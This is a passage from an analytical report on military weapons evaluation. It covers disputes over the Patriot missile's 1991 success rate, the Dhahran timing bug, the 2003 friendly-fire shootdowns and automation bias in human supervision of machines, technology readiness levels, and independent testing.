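which is less than 1 in 60,000. At a success rate of 40%, however, the odds against that result drop to about 17 to 1. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against the Army's claim for Saudi Arabia and much weaker evidence against a moderate success rate. It also assumes that the filmed attempts were a random sample, and reporters often filmed from hotel rooftops, wherever they happened to be staying.

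Many experts thought the videos could not be used to judge Patriot's performance. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) listed their objections: the pictures had no depth, a single camera could not establish a miss distance, the tapes might splice together different engagements, and test ranges use cameras that run at 120 to 250 frames a second. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues, who examined the method in detail, accept that video cannot give the exact miss distance but say this does not matter when the misses are so large. However, they did not remeasure the tapes, and one member of the group had reservations about whether the bright dot Lewis and Postol followed was the warhead.

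The most detailed reply came from the Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis and the physicist Peter Zimmerman. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), they sorted the 29 engagements by the best evidence of failure in each.

| Main evidence of failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Clear misses on video, without reported damage | 4 |
| A dot of light that left the fireball unchanged | 3 |
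| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other reasons | 2 |

They accepted the first eight as failures and disputed the rest. They argued that a heavy object hitting the ground at high speed can flash without any explosive, and that a Scud with a ruined warhead could fall along much the same path as before. A Patriot could hardly pass all of these tests unless it made the Scud disintegrate. They also questioned the geometry behind the clear misses, since Patriots and Scuds often met at an angle. In two of those four cases, they wrote, searchers had recovered Scud debris that contained Patriot parts or had holes from Patriot fragments.

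If that physical evidence is sound, Lewis and Postol's count of zero is wrong. John Conyers, who chaired the House committee, had doubted some of the evidence. The notes to Lewis and Postol's study quote him as saying that in one case an Army officer attributed a hole to a Patriot fragment without any chemical or metallurgical analysis.

The reply offers much less support for the Army's figure. If every disputed failure on the tapes is thrown out, those engagements become unknowns, and the Army still needs its own evidence to call them successes. GAO had looked for that evidence and mostly had not found it.

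### What nobody can now establish

The number of Scuds that Patriots destroyed is unknown but was probably well below 26. In Israel, investigators reached the impact sites quickly. Moshe Arens, a former defense minister, and General Dan Shomron, the wartime chief of staff, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud there, while the Army's 40% estimate implies about six.

Comparing each Army score with the video of the same Scud might have narrowed the range, but the Army kept the individual scores classified. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do a combined study. The Pentagon replied in May that another review would add little to what it knew and be of little use for future upgrades.

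Sending the Patriots was still a reasonable decision. The alternative was to leave cities and bases with no missile defense, and even Postol called the weapon a success for its psychological and political effect. He said that before the war he might have considered a 10% success rate pretty good. A few Patriots dived into the ground, so using them carried some risk, but a buyer could accept that risk and still report the results honestly.

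Officials relied too heavily on the 96% figure. Hildreth writes that the Patriot's reputation helped justify more money for upgrades and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the program to defend the United States against missiles. The House committee worried that in the next war, troops might count on Patriots to stop nearly every missile when they might miss nearly all of them.

### A rounding error at Dhahran

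On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, never fired at it. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

The Patriot's computer stored the time since it was last switched on as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying by 0.1. bad.technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* explains that binary cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third. The computer cut 0.1 off after 24 binary digits, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted.

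Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3.6 million ticks, and

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

In that time a Scud travels nearly 700 meters. After first detecting an object, the radar looked for it again only inside a small predicted area called the range gate, and the clock error moved the gate away from the missile. GAO calculated how far:

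| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At about 20 hours the gate had shifted by half its width, and the system could no longer track a Scud.

Short tests could not expose this error. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, and after an hour the error was a harmless 7 meters. Even a thousand one-hour tests would not have revealed the problem if someone restarted the computer before each one. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and crews left them running. According to GAO, the Army had carried out an endurance test by September 1991, after the war.

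The Army received a warning two weeks before the attack. On February 11, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous operation. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation, and they assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a stretch.

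The Army fixed the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21, the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a correction was on its way, but it did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so a crew that knew the limit could have done it between attacks. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud struck.

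American commanders had turned down recorders because they feared the devices would cause a failure, and Israeli data later revealed a failure. Sullivan and colleagues recommend sending technical staff to war with new high-technology weapons to collect performance data, because crews under attack have no time to do it. They also argue that the program office and the manufacturer should never be the only judges of the results, and that armies should treat a complex weapon's first combat as a continuation of its testing. Stein and colleagues dispute much of the rest of that study but say they agree almost completely with these lessons.

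### Later Patriots

The 1991 results are weak evidence of how well the Patriots in service today work. The Army soon changed the software and fuses, and then bought a different interceptor, the PAC-3. In 1995, GAO described it as a missile meant to collide with its target, whereas earlier Patriots exploded nearby.

The argument about scoring came back with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army claimed a perfect interception record against missiles, though Patriots also shot down friendly aircraft. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who called the claim "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". She noted that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. The record is perfect only if it counts just the missiles that Patriots engaged. Nine out of 23 is not necessarily a bad result, since one of the missiles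 blew itself up and crews have no reason to fire at one that will land harmlessly.

Newer versions of the Patriot have faced a much harder test in Ukraine. In May 2023 Ukraine's air force said that a Patriot had shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and the Pentagon confirmed it. That interception shows that the system can stop a modern ballistic missile. Working out how often it does so also requires a count of the misses, which a country under attack has good reason to keep from the enemy.

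## What happens when people supervise a machine that is usually right?

Patriot batteries did much better against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than they had in 1991. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The targets were relatively slow and, unlike the earlier Scuds, did not break up in flight. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his plane.

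### Three incidents

Early on March 23, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, a Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The battery also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The jet did not answer because its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading straight for them and fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded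 the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They had little idea what else was in the sky. They also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

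The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. Central Command said the missile damaged the radar (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*), while a newspaper report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) said it destroyed the dish. One expert told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but the Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention this.

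After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody returned it to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains how this precaution failed on April 2. The officer directing a battalion's fire saw a report of a ballistic missile and told his batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18.

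An early-warning aircraft had been reporting White's jet as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a research organization that studies military operations. The Patriot crews' screens showed the jet as unknown, and nobody connected the two reports.

The accounts differ on what the radar detected. Central Command's investigators concluded that two batteries and a command center had each mistaken the jet for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes their finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Hawley says radar interference produced a track for a nonexistent missile, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for that missile with its own seeker. In either case, two batteries of the same type can easily make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

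### How automatic was the firing?

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

*The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore, 2019) says that the Army was using a mode that lets missiles fire "without human interaction", and that switching to manual ended the accidents. But the British inquiry, which had access to witness statements, says the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. (It also says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were cut off from headquarters.) In both CNA's and Hawley's accounts of the F/A-18, an operator gave an order and the system fired by itself a few seconds later. So a person acted in both cases, once by following the computer's classification and once without realizing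 what the order would do.

The claim that manual control solved the problem is doubtful. Hawley reports that after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. Without launches, the batteries could not have shot down another aircraft by accident in any mode.

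It is also unclear how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to think. The Ministry of Defence gives them about a minute. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) argue that the operators had enough time to stop both shots and failed because the Army had trained them to trust the system. That seems harsh if they had only 10 seconds and believed a missile was about to hit them. Still, the British inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed.

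### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Hawley, who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the accidents to its design. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There would be little else up there to hit, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would hardly matter. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

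The Army knew this when it fielded the Patriot in 1984, and it told crews not to use automatic mode. It later assigned the Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a person to manage each step. Crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to trust that mode because of a claimed success rate it could not support. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect.

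After 1991 the Army cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem. Operators' training did not include warnings about it, and crews practiced fixed drills. The Army's own board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, later judged the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

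Hawley is partly describing how his own warnings proved right. But the British inquiry also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board made a similar criticism.

### Two error rates

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and Patriots shot down two of them. The error rate depends on whether one divides by flights or by engagements:

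$$\frac{2}{41{,}000} \approx 0.005\% \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{9+2} \approx 18\%$$

Friendly aircraft outnumbered Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the engagements. The first figure makes the Patriot look safer than it was, because it counts flights that never came near a battery and leaves out near misses like the F-16. The 18% comes from only 11 cases, but it matters more when a crew sees a missile warning and has to decide whether to fire. On ordinary duty, crews learn to expect something closer to the first figure, because they watch thousands of aircraft pass without incident.

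### What the Army changed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this and that no organization should count on them to do it.

Hawley thinks the most important change the Army made was accepting that the Patriot system could be wrong. The Army added oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to approve Patriot shots.

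But the Army had not lengthened training much. It had mostly added material to old courses, and it still moved people out of crews before they became really proficient. In 2006, after the war, Hawley's team also observed a test of new Patriot software and saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, far too often. According to Hawley, the people who asked to release that software mostly ignored these problems. In 2017 he wrote that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

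### Experiments on automation bias

People show automation bias when they stop watching closely and miss a problem, or when they follow the machine's recommendation despite having good reason not to. Too many things went wrong at once in Iraq to tell how much each contributed, so researchers have tried to isolate the effect in experiments.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the largest study with a military theme, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase automation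 bias, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a trained crew might behave differently.

Training in the use of AI did not protect doctors from its errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, into two groups and gave them six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model on every case, while the advice available to the other group contained deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. Some of that gap may reflect the second group's lack of correct advice in those three cases rather than harm from the bad advice.

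Other experiments have found that people make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone, with prompts the researchers had prepared, scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

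In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Distrust does not explain all of this gap. Some people left out important symptoms, while others failed to take up a correct suggestion.

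These studies used older models than those now on sale, so the scores are out of date, though the human behavior may not be. Having the machine explain its answers may not prevent either error. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users made a general judgment about whether to trust the AI instead of examining each explanation, so even a system that only appears transparent can gain their trust.

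### When does a human supervisor help?

Suppose a machine is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. Its supervisor catches a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs, but also overrides a fraction *f* of the right ones. The supervisor reduces the total number of errors only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

If a machine is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, a supervisor who catches half of the 100 errors removes 50. But if the supervisor also overrides more than 50 of the 9,900 correct outputs, or about 0.5%, the machine would have made fewer errors alone. If the machine is wrong only 0.1% of the time, that threshold falls to about 0.05%. Supervisors probably also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, because their attention fades.

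This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If letting a bad output through does ten times as much harm as overriding a good one, the supervisor can make ten times as many mistaken overrides before overriding does more harm than good. For a Patriot crew, both errors can kill. A check that stopped both wrong shots in 2003 would have saved three airmen, but if it had also stopped one of the nine correct shots, an Iraqi missile might have hit a base.

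A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can tell good outputs from bad ones and act on that judgment. This takes time, and armies often automate a task because people are too slow at it. Hawley accepts that automatic mode is necessary when many missiles arrive at once. Someone who checks each shot in such an attack may let missiles through.

The supervisor also needs information from somewhere other than the machine. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol on a screen and a missing radio reply, and no other view of the aircraft to check them against. Automation makes this problem worse when it gives people a finished classification instead of the reports and raw data they used to examine. In the F/A-18 case, independent information existed, but the operators had not been following it.

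Loss of skill is the most predictable effect. Operators who rarely control an engagement themselves get less practice, but they have to take over in the hardest cases. They also need to understand how the computer classifies what it detects, so automation can increase the training they need. The Army reduced training instead. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even though American rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years.

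Patriot operators had the formal authority to refuse, but after years of being told to trust the system without question, they lacked encouragement to use it. A long run of correct outputs from an automated system also makes each refusal harder to defend to a superior. The response to an accident also matters. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who failed to abort the missile that killed White, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair. Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

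### People make the same mistakes without automation

CNA mainly argues that having a person decide when to fire offers less protection than many critics of autonomous weapons suppose. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. In 2011, soldiers in Kunar Province who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures moving rocks on a ridge, one apparently carrying a weapon. They opened fire and killed a girl who had been cutting grass with a sickle. During the 2003 fighting in Iraq, 19 of 109 American casualties came from friendly fire, and the Patriot can account for only one of those, Lieutenant White.

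These figures show that removing the automation would not have removed the problem. They are shares of casualties, so they don't show that Patriots identify targets better than soldiers do. That comparison would require knowing how many decisions people and machines each made, and how hard those decisions were.

More recent accidents support this. U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (March 2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American fighters. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles, but Central Command has not confirmed them.

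In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject. Seck summarizes the Navy's investigation in *Five minutes of chaos*. The ship's identification equipment and the data link it shared with the jets had been failing for weeks, but the ship's crew wrongly believed that both were working that night and that all friendly aircraft had landed. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. People made the decisions, but they relied on automatic identification that had already proved unreliable.

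CNA therefore recommends moving human judgment to earlier stages, when people have more time. Planners in 2003 could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the Patriot crews could have checked their tracks against other sensors before any alarm. A similar approach worked in Afghanistan after 2009, when commanders began studying normal civilian activity in an area and positioning forces to reduce their need for heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Those were human decisions about human targets, so it is unclear how far the result applies to missile defense, but a safe corridor would have been available to the Tornado even with its transponder not working.

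## What do technology readiness levels measure, and do they predict trouble?

Officials decide whether a technology is ready to go into a weapon years before any crew depends on it. The Pentagon had no standard scale for that judgment when the Army chose Ford's antiaircraft gun in 1981, but it later adopted one from NASA.

### One radio, nine levels

According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher devised the first technology readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, and nobody formally defined them until 1989. The Pentagon introduced readiness assessments in the 1990s, and the usual scale now has nine levels. Agencies have since written versions for software, and engineers have adapted the scale to machine learning.

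GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) explains the levels with an imaginary aircraft radio. The example skips levels 1, 2 and 4, so the table uses the general definitions for those.

| Level | What somebody has to show | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Papers on the physics it would use |
| 2 | A practical application, still speculative | A concept on paper |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory tests of separate elements | A working circuit |
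| 4 | Basic parts working together in rough form | A few parts connected in a laboratory |
| 5 | Parts working together in realistic simulated conditions | Hand-built versions of all the basic elements, wired together on plywood |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype in a relevant environment | A generic model working in a laboratory |
| 7 | A near-final prototype in an operational environment | A radio in a near-final case, flying on a substitute aircraft |
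| 8 | The final form under expected conditions | The finished radio in the intended cockpit, tested with the equipment around it |
| 9 | The final form on real missions | The same radio working through several test missions |

As a technology moves up the scale, the hardware gets closer to its final form, engineers connect it to more of the system around it, and the test conditions become more like real use. Levels 8 and 9 roughly match developmental and operational testing. A level records what engineers have already demonstrated, although people often treat it as a forecast.

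### Why levels 6 and 7 became the gates

At level 6 the radio is still generic. To go further, engineers have to tailor it to a particular aircraft and then fly it, which costs much more and makes sense only if someone plans to buy it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk for launching a weapon program, and level 7 an acceptable risk for starting engineering and manufacturing development, the phase that Milestone B now opens. In 1999 GAO recommended that the Pentagon require level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. Most of the leading companies it studied wanted level 8. (Space technology is an exception, because it cannot get past level 6 without going into space.)

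Pentagon research organizations normally stopped at about level 5, once they had shown that an idea was feasible. They received about $8 billion a year, while specific weapon programs received roughly $30 billion in development money. A technology therefore often had to join a weapon program to get the funds to mature.

The Air Force had planned to bring the two main technologies of the Airborne Laser, a laser weapon carried on an aircraft, to readiness level 6 or 7 in a research project. In 1996, with the technologies at levels 3 and 4, it launched a weapon program instead, because the research project's funding was in constant danger and future users seemed uninterested. The change won money and support. But the project's former manager told GAO that the new program concentrated less on the basic technical problems and more on meeting every user requirement.

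### How an assessment works

GAO's guide describes a five-step assessment. The program first writes a plan and assembles a team, generally of three to five experts from outside the program. The program manager often recruits them, which is a weak point.

The team then decides which technologies to rate. A technology is "critical" if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements on time and within budget. Engineers usually find the candidates by breaking the product down into its parts. They should record why they left the other parts off the list.

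Next, the team rates each critical technology from evidence such as test reports and schematics. It has to check that the test item and test conditions were close enough to the real system and its operating conditions. The team's report should include management's written response and any dissenting views. Finally, officials act on the ratings. If a technology is immature, they can switch to a proven alternative, relax the requirement, or pay for a plan to mature it. Experts told GAO that a rating stays current for only one to six months.

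In 2006, Congress barred the largest acquisition programs from passing Milestone B until the official in charge certified that their technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. By 2007, according to a briefing by Mandelbaum, Pentagon regulations required a technology readiness assessment for every acquisition program.

Congress weakened that rule in December 2024. The version in force that January, which FindLaw reproduces, still required the official to certify the demonstration on the basis of an independent review. Officials could waive the requirement for critical national security reasons, but the budget documents then had to state clearly that the program had not met the requirements. Congress abolished the certification, the waiver and the budget warning. The official now confirms in writing that the decision took account of a list of factors, including the demonstration.

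The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, removed only one factor, a review by the military's requirements council, according to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments*, still requires an independent assessment before Milestone B, which must identify any critical technology that nobody has successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. The wording seems to allow an official to read about such a technology and approve the program anyway, as long as the record shows that they considered it.

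Neither provision specifies a level by number, but the phrase "relevant environment" defines level 6. Even the older, stricter law therefore required less than the level 7 GAO had recommended.

### GAO's 23 technologies

The case for using the scale as a gate rests largely on GAO's 1999 study. GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies what readiness level each technology had reached when it joined a product. Nineteen of the technologies came from five weapon programs. The other four were commercial and came from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes, only two of the six companies GAO visited.

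Programs that started with key technologies at levels 6 to 8 met their goals for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to meet them. Those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns, partly because of those technologies. GAO published cost and schedule figures for four products. Those for the two Army weapons show the overruns up to that point, not final totals:

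| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (Army) | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT submunition (Army) | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | 8 | None | None |

BAT, short for "brilliant antiarmor submunition", was a small weapon meant to find tanks far behind enemy lines by their sound. A contractor proposed it in 1985, and the Army started a program with little or no review by its own scientists. The listening sensor existed only in paper studies, which put it at readiness level 2, and the other four technologies were at level 3. Engineers had to keep the weapon's own noise down, build microphones with enough range and make the sensor small enough to fit. The Army first built a prototype sensor more than six years after the program began, when full-scale engineering was already under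 way. It had no other weapon that could do the job, so when problems appeared the program manager could only accept delays and higher costs.

BAT's navigation unit turned out better. The contractor first proposed a proven unit, then replaced it with one based on new quartz technology. The program manager asked an Army research center to assess the replacement. The center advised against it, and the program eventually returned to existing technology.

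The Navy was more careful with its Virginia-class submarine. It wanted a periscope that used sensors and cables in place of a long tube through every deck, but made this a requirement only in 1995, after testing one at sea in 1992 and 1993. The Navy also wanted a new rubber-based system for launching torpedoes, but that failed endurance tests. The first submarine got the older system, which was slightly heavier and more expensive, while research on the new one continued.

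### The power to refuse

By 1998 Ford's researchers had brought a night vision system for drivers to readiness level 8. The Jaguar team turned it down because it cost more than the target that researchers and car designers had agreed on in writing. At Ford, a high readiness level made a technology eligible for a car, but the team building and selling the car could still refuse it. 3M similarly held back a fuel cell that customers wanted, even after building 15 prototypes, because the fuel cell had not yet met all its targets.

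The manager of the Comanche helicopter had no such power. The helicopter's infrared sensor and integrated electronics were at level 3, and the manager asked to trade away some requirements because they might not be ready in time. Requirements officials told GAO that they considered the manager too averse to risk and would not accept a refusal. The Army had rated the technologies as a moderate risk on the basis that a research project existed and was running on schedule.

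GAO disagreed when the Pentagon replied that its managers could already reject immature technology. It had found that inflexible requirements forced managers to accept such technology, and that they got no warning from the Army's own risk ratings. Companies also have a stronger motive to be careful, because their customers can refuse to buy a late or expensive product. A readiness rating does little good if the person who receives it cannot act on it. In March 2008, GAO reported that 42 of the 44 critical technologies in the Army's Future Combat Systems were still immature after five years and $12 billion, and the program continued until 2011.

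### How good is the evidence?

The 1999 study had cost and schedule figures for only four products, which contained 13 of the 23 technologies. A comparison that small cannot establish much, especially when the Comanche was still in development. GAO called the submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle successes so far because both had stayed within 15% of their estimates. The amphibious vehicle's main technologies were at level 6 when the program began, but the vehicle later had serious reliability problems, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

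The managers also rated their technologies after they knew how the projects had gone, so someone whose program had run far over budget could easily remember the technology as less mature than it had seemed at the time. GAO had picked the companies for their success and had deliberately included some weapon programs with problems. GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also raised its costs. An ambitious product is likely both to need immature technology and to be hard to build for other reasons.

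The Comanche is a better comparison than the Jaguar. Its rotor and engine started at level 5 and contributed little to the overruns, while its sensor and electronics started at level 3 and contributed a good deal. All of these parts went through the same budget changes, so those changes are less likely to explain the difference.

GAO's *Best Practices* (2006) covered a larger group of 52 weapon programs. Development costs grew by an average of 4.8% in programs that started with mature technology and by about 35% in the rest. But 90% of the programs started with immature technology, so the mature group had only about five. If one of those five had doubled in cost, the group's average growth would have been about 24%.

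Koschnick, Plack and White studied military science and technology programs, which come before weapon programs. They found that programs with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth. This is compatible with GAO's findings about weapons, since a research project and a weapon program spend money on different things. But it suggests that the link between maturity and cost doesn't hold for every kind of program.

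Some researchers have tried to use the levels to make forecasts. *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) combined past readiness data with simulations to estimate schedules for programs early in development. Such models need stronger assumptions the more useful they are. El-Khoury and Kenley (2020) set out these assumptions, including that the levels track risk and that different technologies move through them in comparable ways.

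A low level is therefore a reasonable warning of delays and overruns. A high level is much weaker reassurance.

### What a level leaves out

Mandelbaum warned in the briefing that a readiness assessment is not a risk assessment and does not address how the parts of a system work together. Ford had already had trouble making proven components work together in the Sergeant York. Under GAO's guide, a proven component becomes critical again when engineers use it in a new way or a new setting, so the team has to rate it again. Its level can fall, because a level describes a technology in a particular use. Engineers have also developed readiness scales for whole systems, and *Applying System Readiness Levels* (Malone, 2022) applies one to military programs.

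The steps between readiness levels also differ in size. Ford took its adaptive cruise control from level 5 to level 7 in under two years, while the Comanche helicopter's electronics started at level 3 and had not passed level 5 about ten years later. GAO's guide mentions supplementary scales that address this difference, including a five-point rating of how hard it will be to raise a technology to the level it needs.

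A level also gives no failure rate, which anyone applying the break-even rule would need. A radio that fails on one mission in ten has a 59% chance of getting through five missions without a failure:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

It could reach level 9 that way and still be far too unreliable for a job where a failure costs lives.

People who want approval have reasons to inflate the ratings. GAO warns that contractors may be too optimistic before they win a contract, and that program managers may accept immature technology because they need its promised performance to get funding. Terms such as "relevant environment" mean different things to different organizations, so raters can interpret them generously.

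Leaving a risky technology off the list is easier still. In 2015 the Navy assessed its Columbia-class program, a $126 billion effort to build 12 submarines that carry nuclear missiles. GAO later found that the Navy had not counted several technologies as critical, so Congress may not have seen the full risk as it committed more money. A program may omit a technology because it seems too familiar to need checking, rather than to hide something. When the Army left critical technologies off its list for the Crusader artillery system, the Pentagon blamed this partly on the Army's long experience with them.

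### The cost of waiting for a higher level

A strict readiness requirement can keep useful equipment from people who need it. Hughes had demonstrated its solar cells on the ground by 1985 but did not commit them to its new satellite until the 1990s. The Marine Corps delayed its amphibious vehicle by four years, despite what GAO called an urgent need. GAO acknowledged that separating research from product development may not make the technology mature faster.

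The argument for waiting is that problems are cheaper to fix early. Industry experts estimated that solving a problem before product development begins costs about a tenth as much as solving it afterwards, when a large engineering staff may be waiting. With BAT, the Army could have paid a small team to build and test the listening sensor first. That would have postponed the program's official start, but not necessarily delayed the weapon, because the program had to wait for the sensor anyway.

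Pentagon officials told GAO that a level below 7 can be acceptable if the schedule and budget leave enough time for the technology to mature, and that a higher one may be necessary if the whole product depends on it. Urgent programs rarely have that time. The Pentagon's faster purchasing routes allow even less, and many programs using them have started with immature technology.

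## What does an independent tester add, and what is lost when it shrinks?

Even a high readiness rating is weak evidence of how a finished weapon will perform for ordinary soldiers. In 1983 Congress assigned the judging of finished weapons to an office outside the programs. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that lawmakers at the time believed neither they nor the Pentagon knew how well the most expensive weapons worked.

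The Senate backed the idea by 91 votes to 5. In a 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross attribute that vote to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York gun, which had its worst test results after the vote.

### What the director can and cannot do

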